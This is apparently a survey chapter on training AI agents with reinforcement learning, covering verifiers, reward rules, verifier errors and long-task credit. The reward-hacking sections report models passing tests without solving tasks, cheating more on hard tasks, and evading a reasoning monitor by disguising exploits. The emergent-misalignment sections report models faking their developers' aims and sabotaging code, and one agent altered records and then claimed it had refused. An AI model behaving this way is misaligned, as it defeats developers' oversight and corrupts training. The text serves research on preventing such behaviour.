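Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the verifier's law. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so quick checks allow more updates and accurate checks make each update more useful. The state tests for the mug task have the first four properties but not the fifth, because they give every wrong attempt the same score of 0.

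Developers' choices about what to build strengthen this effect, because a task without a reliable check is less likely to become a training task. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and coding environments came first, and that office work is now a major area of growth. One founder they interviewed attributed this to laboratories' interest in work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

The same selection can happen within a task. Brown, who leads applied research at the environment company Prime Intellect, notes that a completed refund does not show whether the agent handled the customer's situation well. The state tests give a clear message and a confusing one the same score, so training on them would improve the refunds but would improve the messages only by accident.

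Wei also makes the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. If nearly all well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, nearly all solved ones will be too, whatever caused the progress. The argument based on what reinforcement learning needs is stronger than this evidence.

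### How far rubrics and model judges extend training

The main reply to Wei's argument is that a task does not need an exact test if a model can judge the result well enough. Huang and colleagues describe three ways to build such a judge: prompting an existing language model, training a model specifically to judge, and giving a judge tools such as web search to check facts. Trained judges do much better than prompted ones, but they cost more and work less well on unfamiliar tasks. Model judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves.

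Brown proposes using hindsight to write better rubrics. Once an attempt is over, later events may show which action was the mistake. Several models can study the record at length and turn their findings into questions that a judge that is cheaper to run can apply to thousands of attempts. For the shop, one question might be whether the agent confirmed which mug belonged to which item number before it registered a return. Brown warns that the models may agree and still be wrong.

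Results from 2026 suggest that a judge of agents needs to see more than the transcript. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained with a transcript-only judge did worse on BFCL than those whose verifier could also inspect the database. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, judging from the transcript would have classed some damaging attempts as safe refusals, because the agent changed the records and then said it had declined the request. Such cases were rare in the models the study held back for its final test. Only one of 16 damaging attempts by two of these models looked like a refusal.

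In *Fara-1.5*, a program lists every row that changed, and a language model judges whether these are the changes the task called for. Task writers then don't have to specify every acceptable change in advance, and the judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

Models also seem more reliable when the question is narrow. In *AppWorld-UL*, the language model that plays the user decides whether the agent's question matches one on a prepared list and replies accordingly. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of its replies and found four errors. This is encouraging for rubric items such as "the message gives the right amount", but it is much weaker evidence that a model can judge whether a refund was the best solution for Dana, which is the kind of judgement the reply to Wei depends on.

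Developers can also divide the judging between programs and models. Huang and colleagues cite ARE, an environment that uses a program to compare exact values, such as an email's identifier, and a rubric to judge content. In the shop, a program would check the item, amount and method, and a model would judge only the message.

### From several criteria to one reward

The group-relative update needs one number per attempt, so a developer has to combine the results of several tests. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, compare two common rules. If an attempt passes m of M tests, the rewards are:

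r_fraction = m / M

r_all = 1 if m = M, otherwise 0

Suppose the mug task has four tests: one new return, for the red mug alone; one new refund, to a gift card; no change to the blue mug; and no changes to unrelated records. The last column of the table uses a third rule, from *Agent-Diff*. The reward is the share of expected changes that the agent made, or 0 if there was any unexpected change.

| Attempt | Tests passed | r_all | r_fraction | *Agent-Diff* rule |
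|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct return and refund | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct return, no refund | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| No action | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both mugs returned, refund to a gift card | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The fraction rule gives an agent that does nothing half the reward, because an untouched database passes both tests for unwanted changes. An agent that returns the wrong mug gets the same reward. The *Agent-Diff* rule gives no reward for doing nothing, but it too scores both attempts the same.

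With partial credit, the model can still learn something from a group of failed attempts. Suppose one agent in a group of four forgets the refund and the other three do nothing. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. Under the fraction rule, the rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.5625 and their standard deviation is about 0.108, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.1875 / 0.108 ≈ 1.73. A lone full success among three complete failures would have the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.75 and 1, so the update reinforces an attempt without a refund as strongly as it would a correct one.

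Pu and colleagues therefore prefer the all-or-nothing rule, and make more attempts per task so that some succeed. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld using groups of 32. Switching to the fraction rule lowered its score on the standard test tasks by 1.8 percentage points, while reducing the groups to eight lowered it by 16.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward when training on AppWorld, but requires every test to pass in evaluation.

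The choice of scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. On the 224 tasks in *Agent-Diff*, Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash with partial credit (74.9 against 73.8), but fully solved only 52% of the tasks, compared with 67% for Gemini. Rankings can differ partly because the partial score gives more weight to tasks with more expected changes.

Adding a rubric raises the question of whether good style can make up for a wrong result. If the reward were the average of the state verdict and the rubric score, an agent that returned both mugs and wrote Dana a perfect message would get 0.5. A developer could prevent this by multiplying:

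r = s × (0.8 + 0.2q)

Here s is the state verdict, 0 or 1, and q is the share of rubric items that the message meets. A wrong return now gets 0 regardless of the message, and a correct one with half the rubric items gets 0.9. The rubric can still have a large influence despite its small weight. When every attempt in a group handles the return correctly, the rewards differ only because of the messages, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the same spread as in any other group.

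A binary reward discards this detail. It gives the same 1 to an agent that needed four calls and one that needed twelve, and the same 0 to an agent that forgot the refund and one that returned both mugs. It can also hide the reason for a failure. When Pu and colleagues trained a model to repair software, they gave −0.2 to attempts that produced no program change to test, and 0 to those that produced a wrong one. In AppWorld, they gave 0 to an agent that got stuck in an endless loop, but removed an attempt from its group if the server had crashed through no fault of the agent. Scoring that attempt 0 would have trained the model to avoid whatever it was doing when the server crashed.

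## When the verdict is wrong

A verifier can accept an attempt that did not do what the task required, which is a false pass, or reject one that did, which is a false fail. An attempt can also get a wrong score without any error by the verifier. In an infrastructure failure, some part of the system breaks and the training program records the missing result as a failed attempt. All three can happen in the mug task:

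| Fault | What the agent did | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | returned both mugs and refunded them to a gift card | the verifier looks only for a gift-card refund | 1 |
| False fail | returned and refunded the red mug correctly | the verifier also requires the return to have a particular time | 0 |
| Infrastructure failure | registered the right return and asked for the refund | the shop's server stopped answering | 0 |

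### Broken systems scored as failures

Suppose a model makes four attempts at Dana's task. Two succeed, one returns the wrong mug, and one times out because the server is overloaded. If the training program counts the timeout as 0, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it excludes the timeout, the other three scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

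| Attempt | Advantage if the timeout counts as 0 | Advantage if the timeout is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.71 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.71 |
| Wrong mug | −1 | −1.41 |
| Timeout | −1 | none |

An advantage of −1 makes every token in the timed-out attempt less likely, even if it made the same calls as the successful attempts. The attempt that returned the wrong mug also gets a weaker penalty than it should.

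Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes training a model to write short programs that paint flowers. A browser rendered the paintings, and two other models helped to score them. If a render timed out or a scorer did not respond, the attempt got 0, the same as a bad painting. This affected about 1.5% of attempts overall and 5.2% in the worst run. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, fixed the problem by returning no score in such cases and excluding those attempts from their groups. The maintainers' article for the Agentic AI Foundation cites the case as an example of a broken system undermining a well-chosen reward.

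These zeros may not have been random. Renders took 69 to 96 seconds, and the limit was 90. If elaborate paintings take longer to render, the zeros would have trained the model to paint simpler ones.

A single zero can also shrink the differences between the other attempts' advantages. Suppose seven paintings score 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. Their standard deviation is 0.06, and the advantages of the best and worst are 3.3 apart. An eighth painting that scores 0 raises the standard deviation to 0.24 and reduces the gap between those same two paintings to 0.8. Paniego saw this effect when the environment rejected a painting, and his successful runs did not divide by the standard deviation.

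Some timeouts should still score 0, such as those caused by an agent stuck in an endless loop, so the training program has to record why each attempt ended.

### False fails and random errors

When programs that compare an agent's answer with a reference answer make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of these studies, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation. Software tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

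If errors are random, their effect on training is easy to estimate. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right attempts that it rejects. A right attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7, so the gap between right and wrong is 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. The model should still improve, but more slowly. If J is 0, the scores carry no information, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect but not its direction.)

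Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the verifier gave the opposite score on 40% of questions, so that J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the scores were wrong.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. After training, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was accurate. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

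### Why training reinforces a false pass

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. It does not have to be deliberate. The OpenEnv maintainers describe an environment that asked a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Its checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes, so the model could raise its score without learning to draw the pelican.

The group-relative update uses only the score, so it treats a false pass like a correct solution. Suppose one attempt at the mug task correctly returns only the red mug, another returns both mugs but passes a weak verifier, and two more fail. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both accepted attempts have an advantage of 1, so training also makes returning both mugs more likely.

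Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how this process develops. Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are false passes. If the verifier makes no false fails, the share of attempts that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% during training while q rises from 30% to 60%. The average reward rises by 30 percentage points, but the share of attempts that are correct falls from 35% to 32%.

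In general, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as false passes make up a larger share of accepted attempts, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more attempts overall.

Moya and colleagues identify two effects that determine whether q grows. The first is self-reinforcing, because the more common false passes are among the accepted attempts, the more they contribute to the next update. The second depends on how the three groups of attempts differ. For example, if correct attempts tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and false passes are shorter still, an update that favours short attempts will help false passes most.

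The starting share of false passes matters too. In a simple simulation where 10% of accepted attempts were initially false passes, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect false passes from the training record, for instance from sudden changes in the scores, if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. Suppose the verifier checks only for a gift-card refund. Success might require only that refund, or it might also require that the blue mug stay with Dana. The verifier gives every attempt the same score under both definitions, so training proceeds identically and produces the same record. No program can use that record to work out which definition applies.

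More attempts do not help, nor do the model's weights or the details of each update. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on this record alone can be guaranteed to reduce false passes without also reducing correct attempts. Someone who reads Dana's request and checks the database can see that returning the blue mug was wrong, but that person is adding information that the verifier did not provide.

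In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues fully checked some or all of the accepted answers. They adjusted each training update to make the false passes they found less likely, without slowing the overall rise in accepted answers. The model reached 97.2% correct when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The task was designed to be easy to hack, and its answers were simple to check. Auditing long agent tasks would take more effort and produce more mistakes.

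### How many tasks accept wrong work

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code. A language model judged the results, and people checked some of its judgements. The models passed 409 of the tasks this way, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they passed 47 of 89.

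A passing attempt may look like a hack and still be a real solution. Rajan (2026) encountered this problem in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first released in June 2026. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 saw a bug report, the tests and part of the correct patch, and tried to write a different patch that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. It passed on 14 tasks, so the first version reported that 28.6% were hackable.

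Rajan later compared every passing patch with the correct one. On three of the 14 tasks, the supposed exploits were identical to the correct fix or trivially different from it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the right one. A model then wrote test inputs for the other 11 tasks, and on each task at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct one. Without the three misjudged tasks, the rate fell to 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

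The rate also depends on the attacker and on what counts as a wrong patch:

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently from the correct one | Tasks where it differs on a case mentioned in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can behave differently in some unimportant case and still be a valid fix. The last row is closest to training, where an agent does not see the correct patch.

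Rajan also audited R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments for coding agents. An exploit passed on four of the 16 usable tasks, but on two of those the attacker's own description matched the correct fix, so between two and four tasks were hackable.

These audits measure what a model can do when it tries to cheat. False passes are less common in ordinary training data. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had patches that were not identical to the correct one. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In two other training sets, the figures for wrong fixes were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these judgements.

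A small share of false passes may do little harm if it stays small. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps.

Wrong verdicts are a greater risk on hard tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, so that a program could record each time a model used one. They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. In most cases, the models cheated more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. The group-relative update makes the problem worse, because a false pass on a hard task may be the only success in its group and so receive a very large advantage.

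### Hardening verifiers before training

Zeng and colleagues developed an automatic method for closing loopholes. It first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox that the agent cannot change. A program runs the reference solution, records which files the solution creates or changes, and from then on copies only those files to the verifier.

One model then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. If it finds one, a second model proposes a repair. The repair must pass three checks:

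- A review confirms that it does not weaken the task's requirements.
- Known correct solutions still pass.
- A fresh agent can still solve the task from the instruction alone.

The search then starts again on the repaired version. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to make the repairs and stronger ones to test them. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

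| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | Separate sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

On the repaired tasks, most unaided attacks fail, while ordinary attempts succeed almost as often as before. But an attacker that can read the verifier's code still succeeds more than half the time. Zeng and colleagues measured resistance to attacks but did not train a model on the repaired tasks.

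Repairs meant to stop wrong patches from passing can also make correct patches fail. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct patch. In a version of the method without a check for this, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version ran each new test on both the correct patch and the wrong one, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

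### Repairing environments during training

A model may discover new exploits as it improves, so repairs made before training can miss some. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repair tasks while training continues. When a passing attempt looks suspicious, the environment still gives it the full reward, but a second model starts to repair the task. The repaired version replaces the old one only if the suspicious attempt now fails, known correct solutions still pass, and the task's requirements are unchanged.

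Leaving the reward unchanged is meant to avoid teaching the model to hide its hacks. If a monitor penalizes the hacks it detects, the ones it misses still earn full reward, so training favours hacks that are harder to detect.

The repair checks also protect against false alarms. If the suspicious attempt was correct, a fair repair can't reject it while still accepting other correct solutions. In two of the training runs, none of the 448 false alarms led to a change in the environment.

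Lu and colleagues compared this method with several others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which had first seen examples of both honest work and hacking, on 256 coding tasks with eight types of loophole. They then tested it on 120 held-out tasks whose loopholes were still open:

| Method | Hacking during training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
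| No protection | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a program that checks what the code does | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks with suspicious attempts | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring suspicious attempts | 0.23% | 0.10% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, one task at a time | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
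| Repair before training, with fixes copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.31% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, with fixes copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The monitor failed because the model learned to describe its exploits as ordinary engineering. After step 67 of 160, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Removing tasks didn't work either, because of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct attempts has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of raising at least one false alarm in 16 of them. By step 55, this method had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and the model learned to hack on the five that remained.

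Penalizing code for what it did, or simply ignoring suspicious attempts, stopped hacking almost as well as repair during training. Repair's main advantage was that the model learned more. The penalties also hit many correct but slow programs, and ignoring suspicious attempts left the model with nothing to learn from in some groups of attempts. However, the 20 training runs covered almost as many conditions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The tasks also required only a single response, and Lu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on agents that act over many steps.

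Some exploits involve no tampering. On 32 tasks with only two or three tests each, the model found formulas that gave the right answer for the tested inputs but not for others. Lu and colleagues ran the accepted programs on new inputs and looked for disagreements, since two programs that give different answers cannot both be right. They then wrote new tests using a reference solution, which provided information about correctness that the original tests did not. This reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

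Starting the repairs late was much less effective. When Lu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to hack, hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But on the held-out tasks, where the loopholes were still open, the model hacked in 85.7% of attempts.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves outside the environment where it learned to hack. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents describing them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where those exploits worked.

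The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broader misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations but not in agent tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that exploiting the environment is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer means defying its developers, which may be why the misbehaviour does not spread.

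Later experiments support parts of this account. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misbehaviour increased when models began to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no increase. Inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to the level in models that did not hack. The researchers also tried to get the same effect by training a model on documents saying that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and maintained it under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

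Inoculation can also keep the hacking itself from carrying over to prompts that lack the added instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the instruction was in their training prompt, but almost never once it was removed.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available models and got less clear results. The models learned to hack in a range of settings, but their broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three others. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help.

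The same researchers found that the penalty for drifting from a reference model could make hacking harder to detect. Models trained with the penalty still hacked, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Reward hacking does not always lead to broader misbehaviour. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B often hacked rewards after reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding environments, but scored close to zero on tests of broader misbehaviour. Unlike Anthropic's model, they had not been taught about the exploits beforehand. That difference might explain the result, but so might the choice of models or environments.

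A model that passes such tests may still misbehave in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain contextual triggers are present. Anthropic's model, for example, behaved well in chat but not in agent tasks.

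## Long tasks: credit, memory and time

A task's horizon is its length, which developers count in tool calls, turns or elapsed time. (A turn here is one response from the model, which may lead to several calls.) These measures can rank the same tasks differently. Suppose the simulated shop has three jobs for an agent:

| Task | Calls | Turns | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open nine orders one by one to find the red mug, then return and refund it | 12 | 13 | one minute |
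| Refund 40 registered returns with one short program | 40 | 2 | five seconds |
| Return the mug, then refund it once the warehouse has received it | 5 | 6 | three days |

The first task is the longest in turns, the second in calls and the third in time.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The attempt took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the only two changes that mattered were the new account name and the misdirected message. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore define long-horizon tasks by whether the outcome depends on tracking state, maintaining dependencies between steps or recovering from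 errors, rather than by any single count. They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual attempt, since repeated failures can turn 20 necessary operations into 80.

The number of steps a task takes also depends on the model. In one task from *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol needed three steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed 15, though both found the right answer with the same tools and harness. Across 27 models, the number of turns predicted token use better than the number of calls did.

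### How errors compound

If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is

S = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail almost two thirds of 100-step tasks, and its success rate would drop below one half at 69 steps. If it got 99.9% of its steps right, it would complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, and its success rate would not drop below one half until 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that a gain in per-step accuracy too small to notice on short tasks can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

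Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would complete 49% of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord changed his mind because later analyses suggested that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

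Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 97%. The average success rate is 58% at 50 steps and 48% at 100. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 58% at 50 steps would imply 34% at 100. The failure rate here is constant within every task, but agents seem to become more reliable because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes at 100 steps.

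Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high to use in the formula.

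An agent is more likely to complete a long task if it can recover from errors, for example by retrying a rejected tool call. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 workflows that each required 16 actions, although the tools rejected at least one call in every attempt. Each rejected call only used up one of the 32 calls allowed. Returning the wrong mug would be harder to repair, since the shop has no tool for cancelling a return.

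Dependence between steps can also lower success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 attempts by ten models, whose average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on the longest. For most models, the drop from short to medium tasks was already larger than the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. But if errors only cluster in certain attempts, more of the other attempts should be error-free, and success should be higher than the formula predicts. An error rate that rises with task length fits the result better. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found such a rise, partly because models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it.

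Many failed attempts contain the information the agent needed to recover from its error. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed attempts by multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the attempt. In 72% of the attempts, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those attempts no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

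### One score for a hundred calls

The arithmetic above also shows why an agent learns little from a final score on a long attempt. If an agent makes 100 calls, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error, a failed attempt contains 1.6 errors on average. More than 98 of its calls were sound, but the group-relative update makes all 100 less likely. Successful attempts offset this for the sound calls, but training needs many attempts to distinguish the bad calls, because a score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about 100 decisions.

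A developer can add rewards for single steps. In the shop, the agent might earn 0.1 for opening the right order and 0.2 for registering the right return, with the rest for completing the task. The most obvious risk is that the agent collects the small rewards instead of finishing. If it earned 0.1 every time it opened order 1042, opening the order twenty times would earn more than completing the refund. Rewarding only the first opening prevents this.

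Step rewards can also punish good work that the developer didn't foresee. Liu, Tan and colleagues note that scoring against a single reference sequence penalizes an agent that uses a different tool or combines several operations. Their benchmark instead gives each task a graph of the facts and intermediate results that count as progress. A call gets credit if it is the first to establish one of them, or if its output helped a later call to do so. People had to write 11,846 entries for 191 tasks, and the graphs can still miss useful exploration or credit irrelevant calls. The researchers use the graphs to measure efficiency and have not trained a model on them.

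An agent that chooses the reference action more often does not necessarily finish more tasks. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training on tasks of mixed lengths, it chose the reference action 82% of the time, compared with 70% after training only on short tasks. But it completed 27 of 90 attempts, while the model trained on short tasks completed 46, so a reward for matching the reference would have favoured the model that completed fewer.

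Another method is to learn the step credit from final scores. The value network in PPO predicts the expected final score from any point in an attempt. The credit for an action is then roughly the change in this prediction:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts 0.8 before the agent calls `create_return`. If the agent returns both mugs, the prediction might fall to 0.05, and with no immediate reward and γ = 1, the call gets a credit of −0.75. The calls before it keep their credit. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the change from the end of one action to the start of the next, skipping the tool's reply because the model did not write it. The credit is only as accurate as the network's predictions, which have to be updated as the agent changes.

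### Restarting from saved states

More precise credit cannot help if every attempt in a group fails at the same point, because none of them contains the right action. Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SERO*, fill this gap by returning to a moment in a failed attempt and letting an expert program, called an oracle, continue from there. The method adds these steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

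1. From each group with at least one failure, choose a failed attempt and a random moment in it.
2. Restore the environment to that moment, either from a saved copy or by replaying the earlier actions.
3. Let the oracle act until it completes the task or runs out of steps.
4. If it succeeds, train the model to reproduce its actions.

In the shop example, the chosen moment might come just before an agent returns both mugs. The oracle would return only the red one, read the return number and issue the refund, and the model would learn from the return and refund calls. If the moment came after the agent had returned both mugs, no continuation could succeed, so SERO would not use it.

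The later steps of a continuation may lie far from anything the model would reach by itself, so SERO gives them less weight. Let zⱼ be the typical probability per token that the current model gives to the oracle's action at step j. The weight of step k is the product of these values for all earlier steps:

w₀ = 1, wₖ = z₀ · z₁ · … · zₖ₋₁

Each step's weight is the product of the values for the steps before it, and the first step has a weight of 1. If the first three values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the first four steps have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.36. As the model learns the early steps, the weights of the later ones rise. The extra training term has a tenth of the weight of the ordinary one. The oracle is used only during training.

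Rong and colleagues added SERO to two methods, GraphGPO and HGPO, that already assign credit more finely than one score per attempt. They tested it on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ALFWorld the oracle was a planner, and in WebShop it was a program that had been given the product to buy.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop |
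|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GraphGPO | 90.6% → 95.8% | 88.0% → 91.7% | 77.9% → 79.3% |
| 1.5B, HGPO | 92.2% → 94.5% | 87.2% → 90.1% | 73.7% → 77.5% |
| 7B, GraphGPO | 91.7% → 95.6% | 76.3% → 87.5% | 80.5% → 83.7% |
| 7B, HGPO | 94.0% → 94.5% | 90.9% → 91.4% | 74.5% → 79.6% |

Learning the oracle's whole continuation matters because a single corrected action leads the model into a situation it has not learned to handle. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GraphGPO learned only the oracle's first action, its ALFWorld scores fell to 87.8% and 83.9%, lower than without any oracle.

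Part of SERO's gain comes from the additional steps it takes in the environment, though. When Rong and colleagues gave plain GraphGPO roughly the same number, it reached 93.5% and 90.4%. The extra steps alone, without an oracle, produced more than half of SERO's improvement on ALFWorld.

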